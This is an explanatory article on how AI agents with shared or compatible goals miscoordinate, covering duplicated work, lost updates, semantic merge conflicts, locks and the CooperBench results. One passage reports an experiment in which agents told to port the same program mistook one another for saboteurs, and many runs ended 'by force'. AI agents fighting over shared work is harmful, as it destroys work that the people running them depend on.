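# Miscoordination among AI agents that share a goal

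## What is miscoordination, and what is it not?

Miscoordination occurs when AI agents with the same or compatible goals produce a bad joint outcome because of how their actions combine. An agent here is a language model that takes many steps toward an assigned goal, using tools such as a file editor or a calendar. Even when each agent follows its own instructions, they may do the same job twice, wait for each other forever, erase each other's changes or use up a resource they all need. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an organisation that runs one agent can easily run many, and they will almost certainly interact, by design or because their separate tasks use the same systems.

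*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. Two coding agents start work on the same version of a program that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores recent answers so that the program doesn't have to query the database each time, and changes the existing update function to clear the cached copy of a price when it changes. Agent B, working from the old version without a cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each agent's code is correct by itself, and the version-control software merges the two without reporting a conflict. But Agent B's function doesn't clear the cache, so if someone looks up an item that costs 100 and a bulk update then lowers the price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

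A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that takes effect only after someone merges it into the common version. The common version is an example of shared state, which means files, calendars, budgets or records that several agents read and change. Agent A's pull request added a rule to that shared state that every price update must clear the cache. Agent B had never seen the rule, and its pull request broke it.

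The price program is an illustration, but Xia and colleagues also produced the failure with GPT-5.5. They asked it to write a function that tidies a phone number and passes it to an existing helper function. Meanwhile, a scripted change renamed the helper. The new function worked alone and the changes merged without conflict, but the combined program crashed because it called the helper by its old name. Across 12 such helpers, 105 of 108 runs failed this way. However, the researchers had designed the scripted changes to cause a break. When they tested pairs of real pull requests from the same software project, they found one failure in 834 runs. Those real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed the clashes. The mechanism is therefore well established, but its frequency in everyday parallel work is unknown.

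### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. Agents that have the same objective and still fail to cooperate are miscoordinating. If their objectives differ, the failure is conflict. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another, including wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the pricing agents of rival firms keep prices high together.

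Hammond and colleagues' definition of miscoordination requires "a mutual and clear objective" that the agents cannot align their behaviour to achieve. The agents' objectives must be identical, as when team members win a prize together or not at all. Symmetric objectives are not enough, because two agents that each want a prize only one of them can win are rivals. When agents share an objective, there is a best joint result, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it. Hammond and colleagues relax the requirement of identical objectives a little in practice. For example, two self-driving cars with different owners might each gain a few seconds by overtaking on the same road, but a collision would be so much worse for both that their objectives are effectively the same.

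Hammond and colleagues also take their main example from driving. It is safe for everyone to keep left or for everyone to keep right, but a mixture is dangerous. To test a version of this, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5 further, one on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without the extra training failed twice. These results don't show how current agents drive, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the experimenters deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions. Still, each specialised model followed a sound rule, and either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

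Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on this subject, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that a remedy for one of the three kinds of failure can worsen another. Agents that readily defer to a group are easier to organise but also easier to draw into large-scale collusion. Competitive training may make agents harder to exploit, but it risks more conflict. A method that reduces miscoordination may therefore increase collusion or conflict, which measuring miscoordination alone would not reveal.

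### A game with two good outcomes

Game theory can model agents that share a goal as players in a common-payoff game, where every player receives the same payoff and so none gains at another's expense. For example, suppose two jobs, A and B, both need doing, and two agents each choose one at the same time without talking. Both agents score 2 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one.

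| | Agent 2 takes job A | Agent 2 takes job B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes job A | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes job B | 2 | 0 |

There are two equally good outcomes. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could raise the score by changing only its own choice. Picking one is difficult because the agents are interchangeable and so are the jobs, so nothing in the game marks agent 1 as the one for job A. Any reason for agent 1 to choose job A ("it comes first in the list") applies equally to agent 2, so both choose it and score 0.

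Choosing at random helps, but only up to a point. Let agent 1 take job A with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability *q*. They choose differently with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), so the expected score is 2(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*). Identical agents have the same probability, so *q* = *p* and the expected score becomes 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = ½. Two identical agents therefore do best when each flips a fair coin. Their expected score is then 1, half the score of either good outcome, because two of the four equally likely results (AA, AB, BA, BB) are failures.

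Neither agent can raise the score alone. If agent 2 tosses a coin, so that *q* = ½, the score is 1 whatever *p* is. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) works through nearly the same game, with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, and proves that the problem is general. If interchangeable players with a common payoff all use the same strategy, and they can't improve on it by all making the same small change, then no single player can improve on it by changing alone, even by a large amount. The agents in the job game can do better only by moving in opposite directions. If agent 1 raises its probability of job A to ½ + *d* while agent 2 lowers its own to ½ − *d*, the score rises to 1 + 4*d*². But to do this they must settle which of them raises its probability and which lowers it, and that is the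 same coordination problem they started with.

Any visible difference between the agents can break the tie. In another version of the taxi game, one taxi has a permit only for the business district and the other only for the residential area, so there is a single best assignment. Sometimes agents do better by not dividing the work at all. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all take a plain action, and very slightly more if exactly one takes a special role and the other nine support it. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot takes the special role with probability one in ten and otherwise supports, exactly one robot will take it about 39 per cent of the time. Identical robots therefore do much better by all taking the plain action, although this can never achieve the best outcome.

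More options make it easier to choose differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that with *n* options, an agent that picks uniformly at random avoids its partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half for two jobs and nine tenths for ten. Two copies of an algorithm that uses no randomness and receives the same input will always make the same choice, however many options there are. Language models fall in between. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models open questions, such as to name any city in the world, and told them that they would be rewarded only for differing from another model. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of people. The models' answers date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

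One message would settle the job game. As Hammond and colleagues point out, neither agent has a reason to lie, so one can announce its choice and the other can work around it. If both announce at once, they face the same problem in choosing what to announce. Most agents can send messages, but messages help only if the agents know there is something to settle. They know this in the job game, but in the price program, neither agent had any sign that caching and bulk updates were connected.

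### From identical to incompatible goals

Agents can share goals to different degrees, and at one extreme their goals are identical. This is rare among people. Two players on a sports team both want to win, but each may also want to score the deciding point. It is easy to arrange with AI, because one owner can give any number of agents the same objective.

Compatible assignments are a little further along. Each agent has its own task, and all the tasks can succeed together, as with the cache and the bulk update. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CooperBench* entirely from such pairs and wrote joint solutions to make sure the tasks were compatible.

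Classifications differ on cases where agents of separate users deplete a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant does little harm, but if everybody has one, no tables remain to book and many stand empty in the evening. Hammond and colleagues classify the depletion of common resources as conflict, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources classifies it as a failure of the shared environment. Whether the restaurant case is miscoordination or conflict arguably depends on what the users want. If each would be content with one table and the assistants simply take no account of one another, the goals are compatible and the failure is miscoordination. If each user would keep all the reservations even after learning how they harm everyone else, it is conflict.

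Who controls the agents is a rough guide to whether they share a goal. When one organisation runs all of them, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sees the main concern as whether they work well together; agents run by different organisations may also pursue diverging interests.

At the far end, the agents' goals are incompatible, and no joint outcome satisfies them all. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told each of three agents to move the same program to a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first, and they soon mistook one another for saboteurs. With the model Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

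### Miscoordination and incompetence

A team can also fail through incompetence, when one of its members cannot do the work. To distinguish this from miscoordination, we can ask whether each agent could have done its part alone. Xia and colleagues measure this by running the same tests on agent A's changes alone, on agent B's alone, and on the two combined. They count only the tests that fail on the combined changes but not on either agent's changes alone.

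The precaution matters because a fault in one agent's changes can look like a failure of coordination. At first the researchers tested each agent's changes only against that agent's own tests, but tested the combination against both sets. Some changes broke one of the other task's tests on their own, but the failure appeared only after the merge. When the researchers ran the same tests every time and discarded the agents' edits to the test files, nearly all the apparent clashes between real pull requests disappeared.

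A second check is to supply the missing information and see whether the failure goes away. In the experiment with the renamed helpers, GPT-5.5 produced working combined code in 89 of 108 runs when given a short message describing the finished change, so it already had the ability to do the task. However, the message was complete and accurate, and agents working at the same time could not count on receiving one like it.

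One can also compare a team with a single agent that does all the work. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write 51 small program components from full descriptions. A single agent's code passed 89 per cent of the tests. When two agents each wrote half of every component, their code passed 58 per cent. The 11 per cent that the single agent failed has nothing to do with coordination. The whole difference of about 30 points cannot be treated as a natural rate of miscoordination either, because Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries (tables of labelled entries), and hid from both the lines of code that would have settled which to use. In a further comparison, Chacón Sartori attributed 16 points to coordination itself and 11 to the hidden information.

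One might object that miscoordination is just incompetence at teamwork, since anticipating a partner is a skill like any other. Hammond and colleagues come close to this view, as they expect such failures to recede as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that coordination does not follow naturally from the intelligence or good behaviour of individual agents. On either view, an agent can pass every test of its own work and still take part in miscoordination.

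The usual way of finding a culprit, which is to check whether each agent broke an instruction, is therefore useless. In the price program, agent A was told to add a cache and agent B was told to add bulk updates. Both features work, but the program still shows a price of 100 for an item that costs 80. A person who assigned both tasks might have foreseen the clash, but neither agent's instructions included the rule that would have prevented it.

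## Why do agents with one goal do the same work twice?

Agents often repeat each other's work because they reason alike and the work hasn't been divided between them. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that shared notes while improving a program that reads XML, a common format for structured data. They started from equivalent versions, and both decided to make the program reject duplicate attribute names. One agent submitted this feature and set a new best score of 8.74. Two minutes later the other submitted a nearly identical version, which also scored 8.74. Both agents then built the same second feature too. All of this happened within 13 minutes, and neither repeat improved the best score. One agent had claimed the second feature in the shared notes, but the other had last read them before the claim appeared.

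The two agents faced the same problem as the players of the job game, but with more jobs to choose from. Each looked at the same program, saw the same obvious next step and had no reason to leave it to the other.

### How many jobs get done

Suppose *n* agents each choose one of *m* equally useful jobs at random, without knowing what the others choose. One agent misses a particular job with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so all *n* agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ. At least one agent therefore does the job with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all *m* jobs gives the expected number of different jobs that get done:

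*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ)

If 30 agents each pick one of 30 jobs independently and at random, they cover about 19 jobs on average and leave 11 undone, although assigning one agent to each job would cover them all. Adding agents is an inefficient remedy. Sixty agents still leave about 4 of the 30 jobs undone on average, and it takes about 100 to reduce that to one. A longer list of jobs reduces duplication much more, since 30 agents choosing among 300 jobs cover between 28 and 29 different ones on average.

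Agents can do much worse than random choice if they favour the same job. If all 30 agents pick the same job, they cover one job and leave 29 undone. If each agent has a 60 per cent chance of picking the same favourite job and otherwise picks at random from the other 29, they cover about 11.

Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment, all running the same model, and told them to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of changes to the program, named "mvp-game-loop". MVP stands for "minimum viable product", so all 18 had probably set out to build the same first playable version. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code.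 These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the information they have. Agents that match in all three make the same choices, even when there are very many options. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* (2026), ten agents with identical prompts proposed ways to train a small language model, and their proposals fell into about 41 distinct groups of ideas. A single agent had produced about 39 in an earlier trial, and a team of specialists with different roles had produced 74. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of the surrounding software, but the nine extra copies seem to have added very little variety.

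It is less clear whether different models also think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputed this after repeating the test with 15 newer models and finding one dominant answer and many rarer ones. It also noted that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and that a change of prompt made the answers more diverse. Still, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers from the newer models compared time to a river. Agents choosing jobs will duplicate a lot of work if most of them favour the same job, however varied the remaining choices are.

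### Why thinking about the partner doesn't help much

Agents could avoid duplicating work if each predicted what the other would do and chose something else. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) tested this with two copies of a small open model, which had ten steps to take eight targets. The agents chose at the same time and could not send messages. In one version a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in the other only if both did. Without special instructions, the agents finished 96.7 per cent of the episodes in which they had to choose the same target, but only 40.7 per cent of those in which they had to choose different ones.

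Telling each agent to predict its partner's choice raised success at spreading out to 72.7 per cent and lowered success at meeting to 86.7 per cent. But an agent predicting its own copy only repeats its own reasoning. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to take the red ball, it switches to blue, while agent 2 makes the same prediction about agent 1 and also switches to blue. When the agents had to spread out, their predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time.

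A visible difference can break the tie, as the permits did in the taxi game, but the agents also need a rule that turns the difference into a division of work. Yuan and colleagues wrote instructions for working out a division from the visible scene, for example by putting the targets in order and sharing them out. When both agents had the same description and the model used no randomness, these instructions worked in 0.7 per cent of the episodes that required spreading out. Naming the agents A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7 per cent, and naming them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100 per cent. But without the instructions, and again without randomness, a Leader and a Follower completed no episodes, because neither name indicates which target to take.

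Agents can also use randomness to make themselves different. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, point out that identical agents need randomness even to take turns, because they have to agree on who goes first. If each agent draws a random number and announces it, the agents can take jobs in the order of their numbers. With 30 agents and numbers of 20 binary digits, the chance that all the numbers differ is about 99.96 per cent.

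Choosing at random works much less well without an announcement. To take all eight targets in four steps, two agents choosing at random must pick different targets at every step, when eight, six, four and two remain. The chance of that is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out, so that people who cannot talk expect one another to choose it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but people do much better because they tend to choose numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on such games. The models often matched or beat people, though they did worse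 when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed with one another more.

A focal point helps agents meet for the same reason that it makes them collide. For Yuan and colleagues' agents, it was largely a target's place in the list. When one agent saw the list in reverse order, the results of the two tasks nearly changed places:

| Episodes completed by agents without special instructions | Agents must spread out | Agents must meet |
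|---|---|---|
| Both see the same list | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| One sees the list reversed | 94.7% | 0% |

Shuffling a list of jobs separately for each agent is therefore an easy way to reduce duplication, but it would ruin a task in which the agents have to choose the same thing. Telling agents to look for a focal point does not reliably make them meet. When Yuan and colleagues told their agents to take whatever stood out, success at meeting fell to 42 per cent.

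### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Agents with identical prompts don't always duplicate work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents and assigned each one a section of the code.

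With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models produce. The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the larger team missed 9 that the independent agents found. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody had assigned them roles.

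By these totals the team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison isn't fair because about half of its flaws lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The experiment is good evidence that agents given the same prompt can spread out over a large search, but weak evidence that a forum makes the search more efficient, especially as the totals leave out any effort that went into finding the same flaw twice.

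The agents that built ray tracers could communicate too, so a forum alone can't explain the difference. The task probably matters more. Fifteen software projects contain many places to look, so *m* in the job-choice formula is large. Also, a flaw that one agent has reported is no longer new, which gives the others a reason to search elsewhere, whereas a second ray tracer still satisfies an instruction to make something impressive.

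### Teams outside the laboratory

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives agents their own computers and a group chat and lets the public watch them pursue open-ended goals. In its first season, in 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 30 days. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they duplicated the work of tracking donations. While Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a fundraising page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tried to set one up and failed. The agents did try to divide the social media platforms among themselves, and the one responsible for Reddit worked there until the site suspended it for being a bot.

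Agents in the Village can also repeat their own earlier work. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* covers the project after it had grown to 27 agents. Each agent summarizes its memory as it works, and if the summary leaves out a finished step, the agent may do that step again. The agents also rediscover lessons they have already written down, because they rarely reread their own records.

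However, when the organisers told the agents to choose their own goals, the choices ranged from generative art to news digests, according to AI Digest's model-written summary of that period. This is the opposite of what happened with the ray tracers, likely because the Village mixes models from several companies, each with its own accumulated memory. This variety hasn't obviously made the group productive. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that in a few trials, a single agent given a Village goal was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky also cautions that the Village shows what can happen and is not a controlled experiment.

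*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (De Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents carried water, food and medicine to victims in a building. Every agent knew the whole map and broadcast a message at each step. But in one run, two agents ended up in the same room seven times because one kept following the other. With a simple program that had no language model, two agents ended up in the same room only once. Over all the scenarios, that program rescued 34 victims, while the best of the language models, which were small and are now old, averaged 28.5. Under one of the program's rules, an agent left a victim to a closer agent if that agent could provide everything the victim needed, so the agents' positions determined who went where.

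### When repetition is useful

Some work is worth doing twice. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 25. The agents that searched for security flaws did this kind of repeat work when they reviewed one another's findings.

Backup copies of slow jobs are another example. Suppose a job takes one hour nine times out of ten and ten hours otherwise, for an average of 1.9 hours. If two agents start it and the team uses whichever result comes first, the average falls to 1.09 hours, provided the delays are unrelated. The benefit is greater when a project has to wait for its slowest part. If 30 such jobs run side by side, the chance that all finish within an hour is about 4 per cent without backups and about 74 per cent with a backup for each.

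Both calculations assume that the two attempts fail for different reasons, which is doubtful when they come from copies of one model. If the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, the pair still misses one fault in five. For this reason, Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns against treating agreement among such agents as confirmation. The similarity that makes agents repeat work by accident also makes the repeated work less useful as a check. A second reviewer that uses a different model or method would be better.

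Agents can also work along the same lines without repeating the same work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) followed ten teams of AI agents trying to correct faults in models' behaviour. Most teams settled on one kind of method part-way through, and on average about a fifth of the final score came after that point. Concentrating on a promising method let them refine it, though it may have kept them from finding a better one.

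A second attempt is useful if it might change the result, as when a review reveals a mistake or a backup finishes before the original. That chance must also be worth more than whatever else the agent could have done. The second version of the XML feature might have served as a check on the first, but the agent submitted it as new work, and it could have spent the time on a feature that nobody had built. Planning helps because the person in charge can decide how many attempts are worth making, make them differ, and stop the spare ones once a result arrives.

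When duplicate work isn't wanted, agents can claim jobs before starting. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found that coding agents did less duplicate and conflicting work when they coordinated through a shared system that logs their actions. But claims work only if the jobs are separate. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name. This worked while there were many failing tests to choose from. But compiling Linux was effectively one large task, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the Linux files and the new one for a random selection, so that each agent had different bugs to fix.

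## How do agents overwrite or break each other's changes?

The 16 agents that all fixed the same compiler bug also overwrote one another's fixes. Programmers call this a lost update. It happens when an agent edits an old copy of a file and saves it over the current version, erasing a change that another agent made in the meantime.

1. The file shows a balance of £1,000.
2. Agent A reads the file because it wants to book a room.
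3. Agent B reads the same file because it wants to order food. Both agents now have a copy that shows £1,000.
4. Agent A books a room for £300, adds the booking to its copy and saves the file with a balance of £700.
5. Agent B orders food for £200, adds the order to its own copy and saves the file with a balance of £800.

Agent B's save replaces the whole file, so the room booking disappears and the balance shows £800 when only £500 is left. Both agents subtracted correctly, and neither saw an error message. If agent B had read the file after agent A saved it, the balance would be right. The longer an agent works between reading a file and saving it, the more likely another agent is to change the file in the meantime, and a language model can work for a long time from text it read at the start.

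### Textual and semantic conflicts

Version-control software catches many of these clashes. Git, the most widely used such program, compares each agent's version with the version both started from. If the agents changed different parts of a file, Git puts both changes into the merged version. If they changed the same lines, Git stops and reports a textual conflict, and someone has to combine the two changes or choose between them. If an agent resolves the conflict by keeping only its own lines, the result is still a lost update.

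Textual conflicts are common among coding agents. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 pull requests that agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 27.67 per cent had textual conflicts. It gives no matching figure for human programmers, so agents may not be worse than people. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4 per cent of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with others. It also replayed the merging of 747 pairs, and found conflicts in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different ones. Of these conflicts, 42 per cent were over whole files, as when one agent deletes a file that the other has changed. The higher rate for different agents is surprising, because identical agents often make the same choices. But nobody assigned agents to projects at random, so the projects may account for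 the difference.

The cache and the bulk update in the price program were a semantic conflict: two changes that merge without a textual clash but don't work together. A few lines of code are enough to cause one. Suppose a program has this function for reducing a price:

```python
def discount(price, rate):      # 0.2 means 20 per cent
    return price * (1 - rate)
```

Agent A finds whole percentages easier to read, so it changes the function and corrects every existing line that uses it:

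```python
def discount(price, rate):      # 20 means 20 per cent
    return price * (1 - rate / 100)
```

Agent B, still working from the old version, adds a line to a different file:

```python
sale_price = discount(50, 0.2)
```

Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict because they are in different places. Agent B's line gives the correct price of 40 in its own copy, but 49.90 in the merged program, because the function now treats 0.2 as 0.2 per cent. The program doesn't crash, so the mistake may stay hidden until someone tests the merged version or a customer notices the price.

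According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), research on merging divides these conflicts more finely, into textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference. Roughly, syntactic interference means the merged text isn't valid code, build interference means the code is valid but can't be built into a program, and semantic interference means the program runs but does the wrong thing. The broad sense of "semantic conflict" covers these last three types, because each can arise after Git reports a successful merge. *AgenticFlict* looked only for textual conflicts, so how often semantic conflicts occur in ordinary work remains unknown.

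### Locks, version checks, separate copies and file ownership

A lock is a marker that lets only one agent at a time use a file. Agent A takes the lock before it reads the budget and releases it after saving, so agent B can't read the file until it shows £700. The lock has to cover the reading as well as the saving, because if the agents lock the file only while they save, both can still read £1,000 beforehand, and the room booking disappears as before.

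Locks work only if agents use them properly. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting didn't help. Locks can also cause deadlock, in which each agent holds something another needs and none can proceed.

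The usual alternative is a version check before writing, which programmers call optimistic concurrency control. Any agent may read the file at any time, but it notes the version number it read. When agent B tries to save its edited copy of version 1, the system rejects the save because agent A has already saved version 2. Agent B must then read the file again and redo its edit.

A version check prevents lost updates without making any agent wait, but it wastes work on busy files. If other agents change a file at random moments, *r* times an hour on average, an edit that takes *t* hours passes the check with probability e⁻ʳᵗ. With six changes an hour and a ten-minute edit, *rt* is 1 and the probability is about 37 per cent. Splitting the file into ten parts with equal traffic reduces *rt* to 0.1 and raises the probability to about 90 per cent. When Lin replaced the locks with version checks,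 the system became simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. A version check on a single file would also miss the discount error, because the two agents changed different files.

Giving each agent a separate working copy postpones clashes until the agents merge their work. Carlini's compiler agents each had their own copy of the project and a file for claiming tasks. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but the model could usually resolve them. Lecture slides from UT Austin generalise the design to any method of claiming a task that lets only one agent succeed, combined with any method of keeping the agents' files separate. For instance, an agent can claim a task by creating a folder with the task's name, which fails if the folder already exists.

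When agents work in separate copies, semantic conflicts have to be caught by testing the merged version. Near the end of Carlini's project, the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added new ones, until Carlini set up automatic tests that every change had to pass. But testing one part at a time can still miss faults that appear only when parts are combined. Carlini also had to search for pairs of files that failed together under the new compiler, although each worked without the other. Testing every pair soon takes many test runs, since 100 files make 4,950 pairs.

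Strict testing also causes problems when many agents work at once. Lin at first required the whole program to be correct before every change, so a single small error could halt the system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in one another's way. Lin also tried having one agent check and merge everybody's work, but it became a bottleneck for hundreds of others. The system ran better when Lin removed that agent and tolerated a small, steady number of errors, which one agent was meant to clean up in a copy before release. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour. Tolerating errors suits a research project such as Cursor's experimental web browser, but it would be risky for the conference budget, where an agent might spend money based on a wrong balance before another agent corrected it.

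File ownership, in which only one agent may change each file, prevents lost updates and textual conflicts. It doesn't prevent the discount error, which would have happened even if agent A had owned the file with the function and agent B had owned the file with the sale price. Ownership also makes some jobs awkward, because an agent that needs a change in another agent's file has to ask the owner and wait, or find a way to do the job without changing that file.

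### Assigned and self-chosen work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested what happens when agents choose their own work instead of receiving it from a central program. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams worked on one of three coding projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. Every project consisted of 20 short functions, each in its own file with its own tests.

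The researchers also varied how much the functions depended on one another. In the most parallel version of a project, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. In the mixed version, 10 functions formed a chain in which each depended on the one before it, and in the most serial version the chain had 16 functions.

Such chains limit how much faster a team can be than one agent. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, then *s* workers can speed it up by at most

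1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90 per cent of it can run in parallel. Five agents need 10 minutes for the serial part and 90/5 = 18 minutes for the rest, so they finish in 28 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. If only 20 per cent of the job can run in parallel, they need 84 minutes and are about 1.2 times as fast. This calculation ignores the time agents spend on messages and mistakes, so real teams should do worse.

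When a program assigned the functions in advance, the results followed the predicted order. Teams gained most on the parallel projects and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel projects they fell short of Amdahl's limit overall, though the shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was not statistically significant. When the agents chose their own functions, the teams did much worse:

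| Median | Assigned work | Self-chosen work |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical self-organising team took longer than a single agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues observed agents writing to the same file at the same time, overwriting files a teammate had written in an earlier round, and starting functions before the ones they depended on were ready. The agents also exchanged more messages and had more idle rounds, in which they communicated but completed nothing. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

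Each function had its own file, so two agents writing to the same file were usually doing the same job, and many of the overwrites resulted from this duplicated work. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function. One said its version would round to two decimal places and another said three, so the function's behaviour depended on which version was kept.

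The agents overwrote one another even though the system had a lock that refused an edit if another agent held the file. This was probably because the lock covered saving a file but not reading it. In each round, all the agents composed their replies at the same time, from the same information, and the system then carried out the edits. The lock could prevent two agents from saving a file at the same time, but they had already written their edits without seeing each other's versions. It also didn't stop an agent from replacing a file in a later round.

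Self-chosen work did have one advantage, which is that agents can take over functions a slow agent hasn't finished. With fixed assignments, the others have to wait. The last row of the table shows this wait, calculated as the slowest agent's time in a round minus the average. With assigned work, it was longer on the mixed projects (3.91 seconds) than on the parallel ones (1.73 seconds), because more of the work depended on earlier functions. These delays were short, but they could matter more in jobs where one step takes hours.

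The experiment favoured assigned work in one respect, since the program that divided the functions knew all the dependencies in advance, whereas in most real projects somebody has to discover them. But the figures for self-organising teams leave out some of their worst results, because the researchers repeated runs that didn't finish within the time limit, and all 91 repeats were for these teams. The failed tests include tests that agents ran while still working, so 19 failures don't necessarily mean 19 faults in the finished project.

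### CooperBench

In the study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, a good division of work could keep every agent out of the others' files. CooperBench makes this difficult by giving two agents features to build that affect the same code. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. In 77 per cent of the tasks, even the correct solutions that people wrote separately for the two features conflict.

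Khatua and colleagues gave each agent one feature to build and its own isolated copy of the project. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. When both had finished, the researchers tried an ordinary Git merge. If the result didn't pass, they tried keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflicted, and then used a small model they had trained to resolve trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. They then ran the tests for both features on the merged program, and counted the pair as successful only if all the tests passed.

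Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 183 tasks and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on 168, or about a quarter of the total. A single agent implementing both features succeeded on 315 tasks with GPT-5 and 307 with Claude. Khatua and colleagues call this difference the coordination gap. It was widest for tasks of medium difficulty. They suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination when the coding is easy but not when it gets harder.

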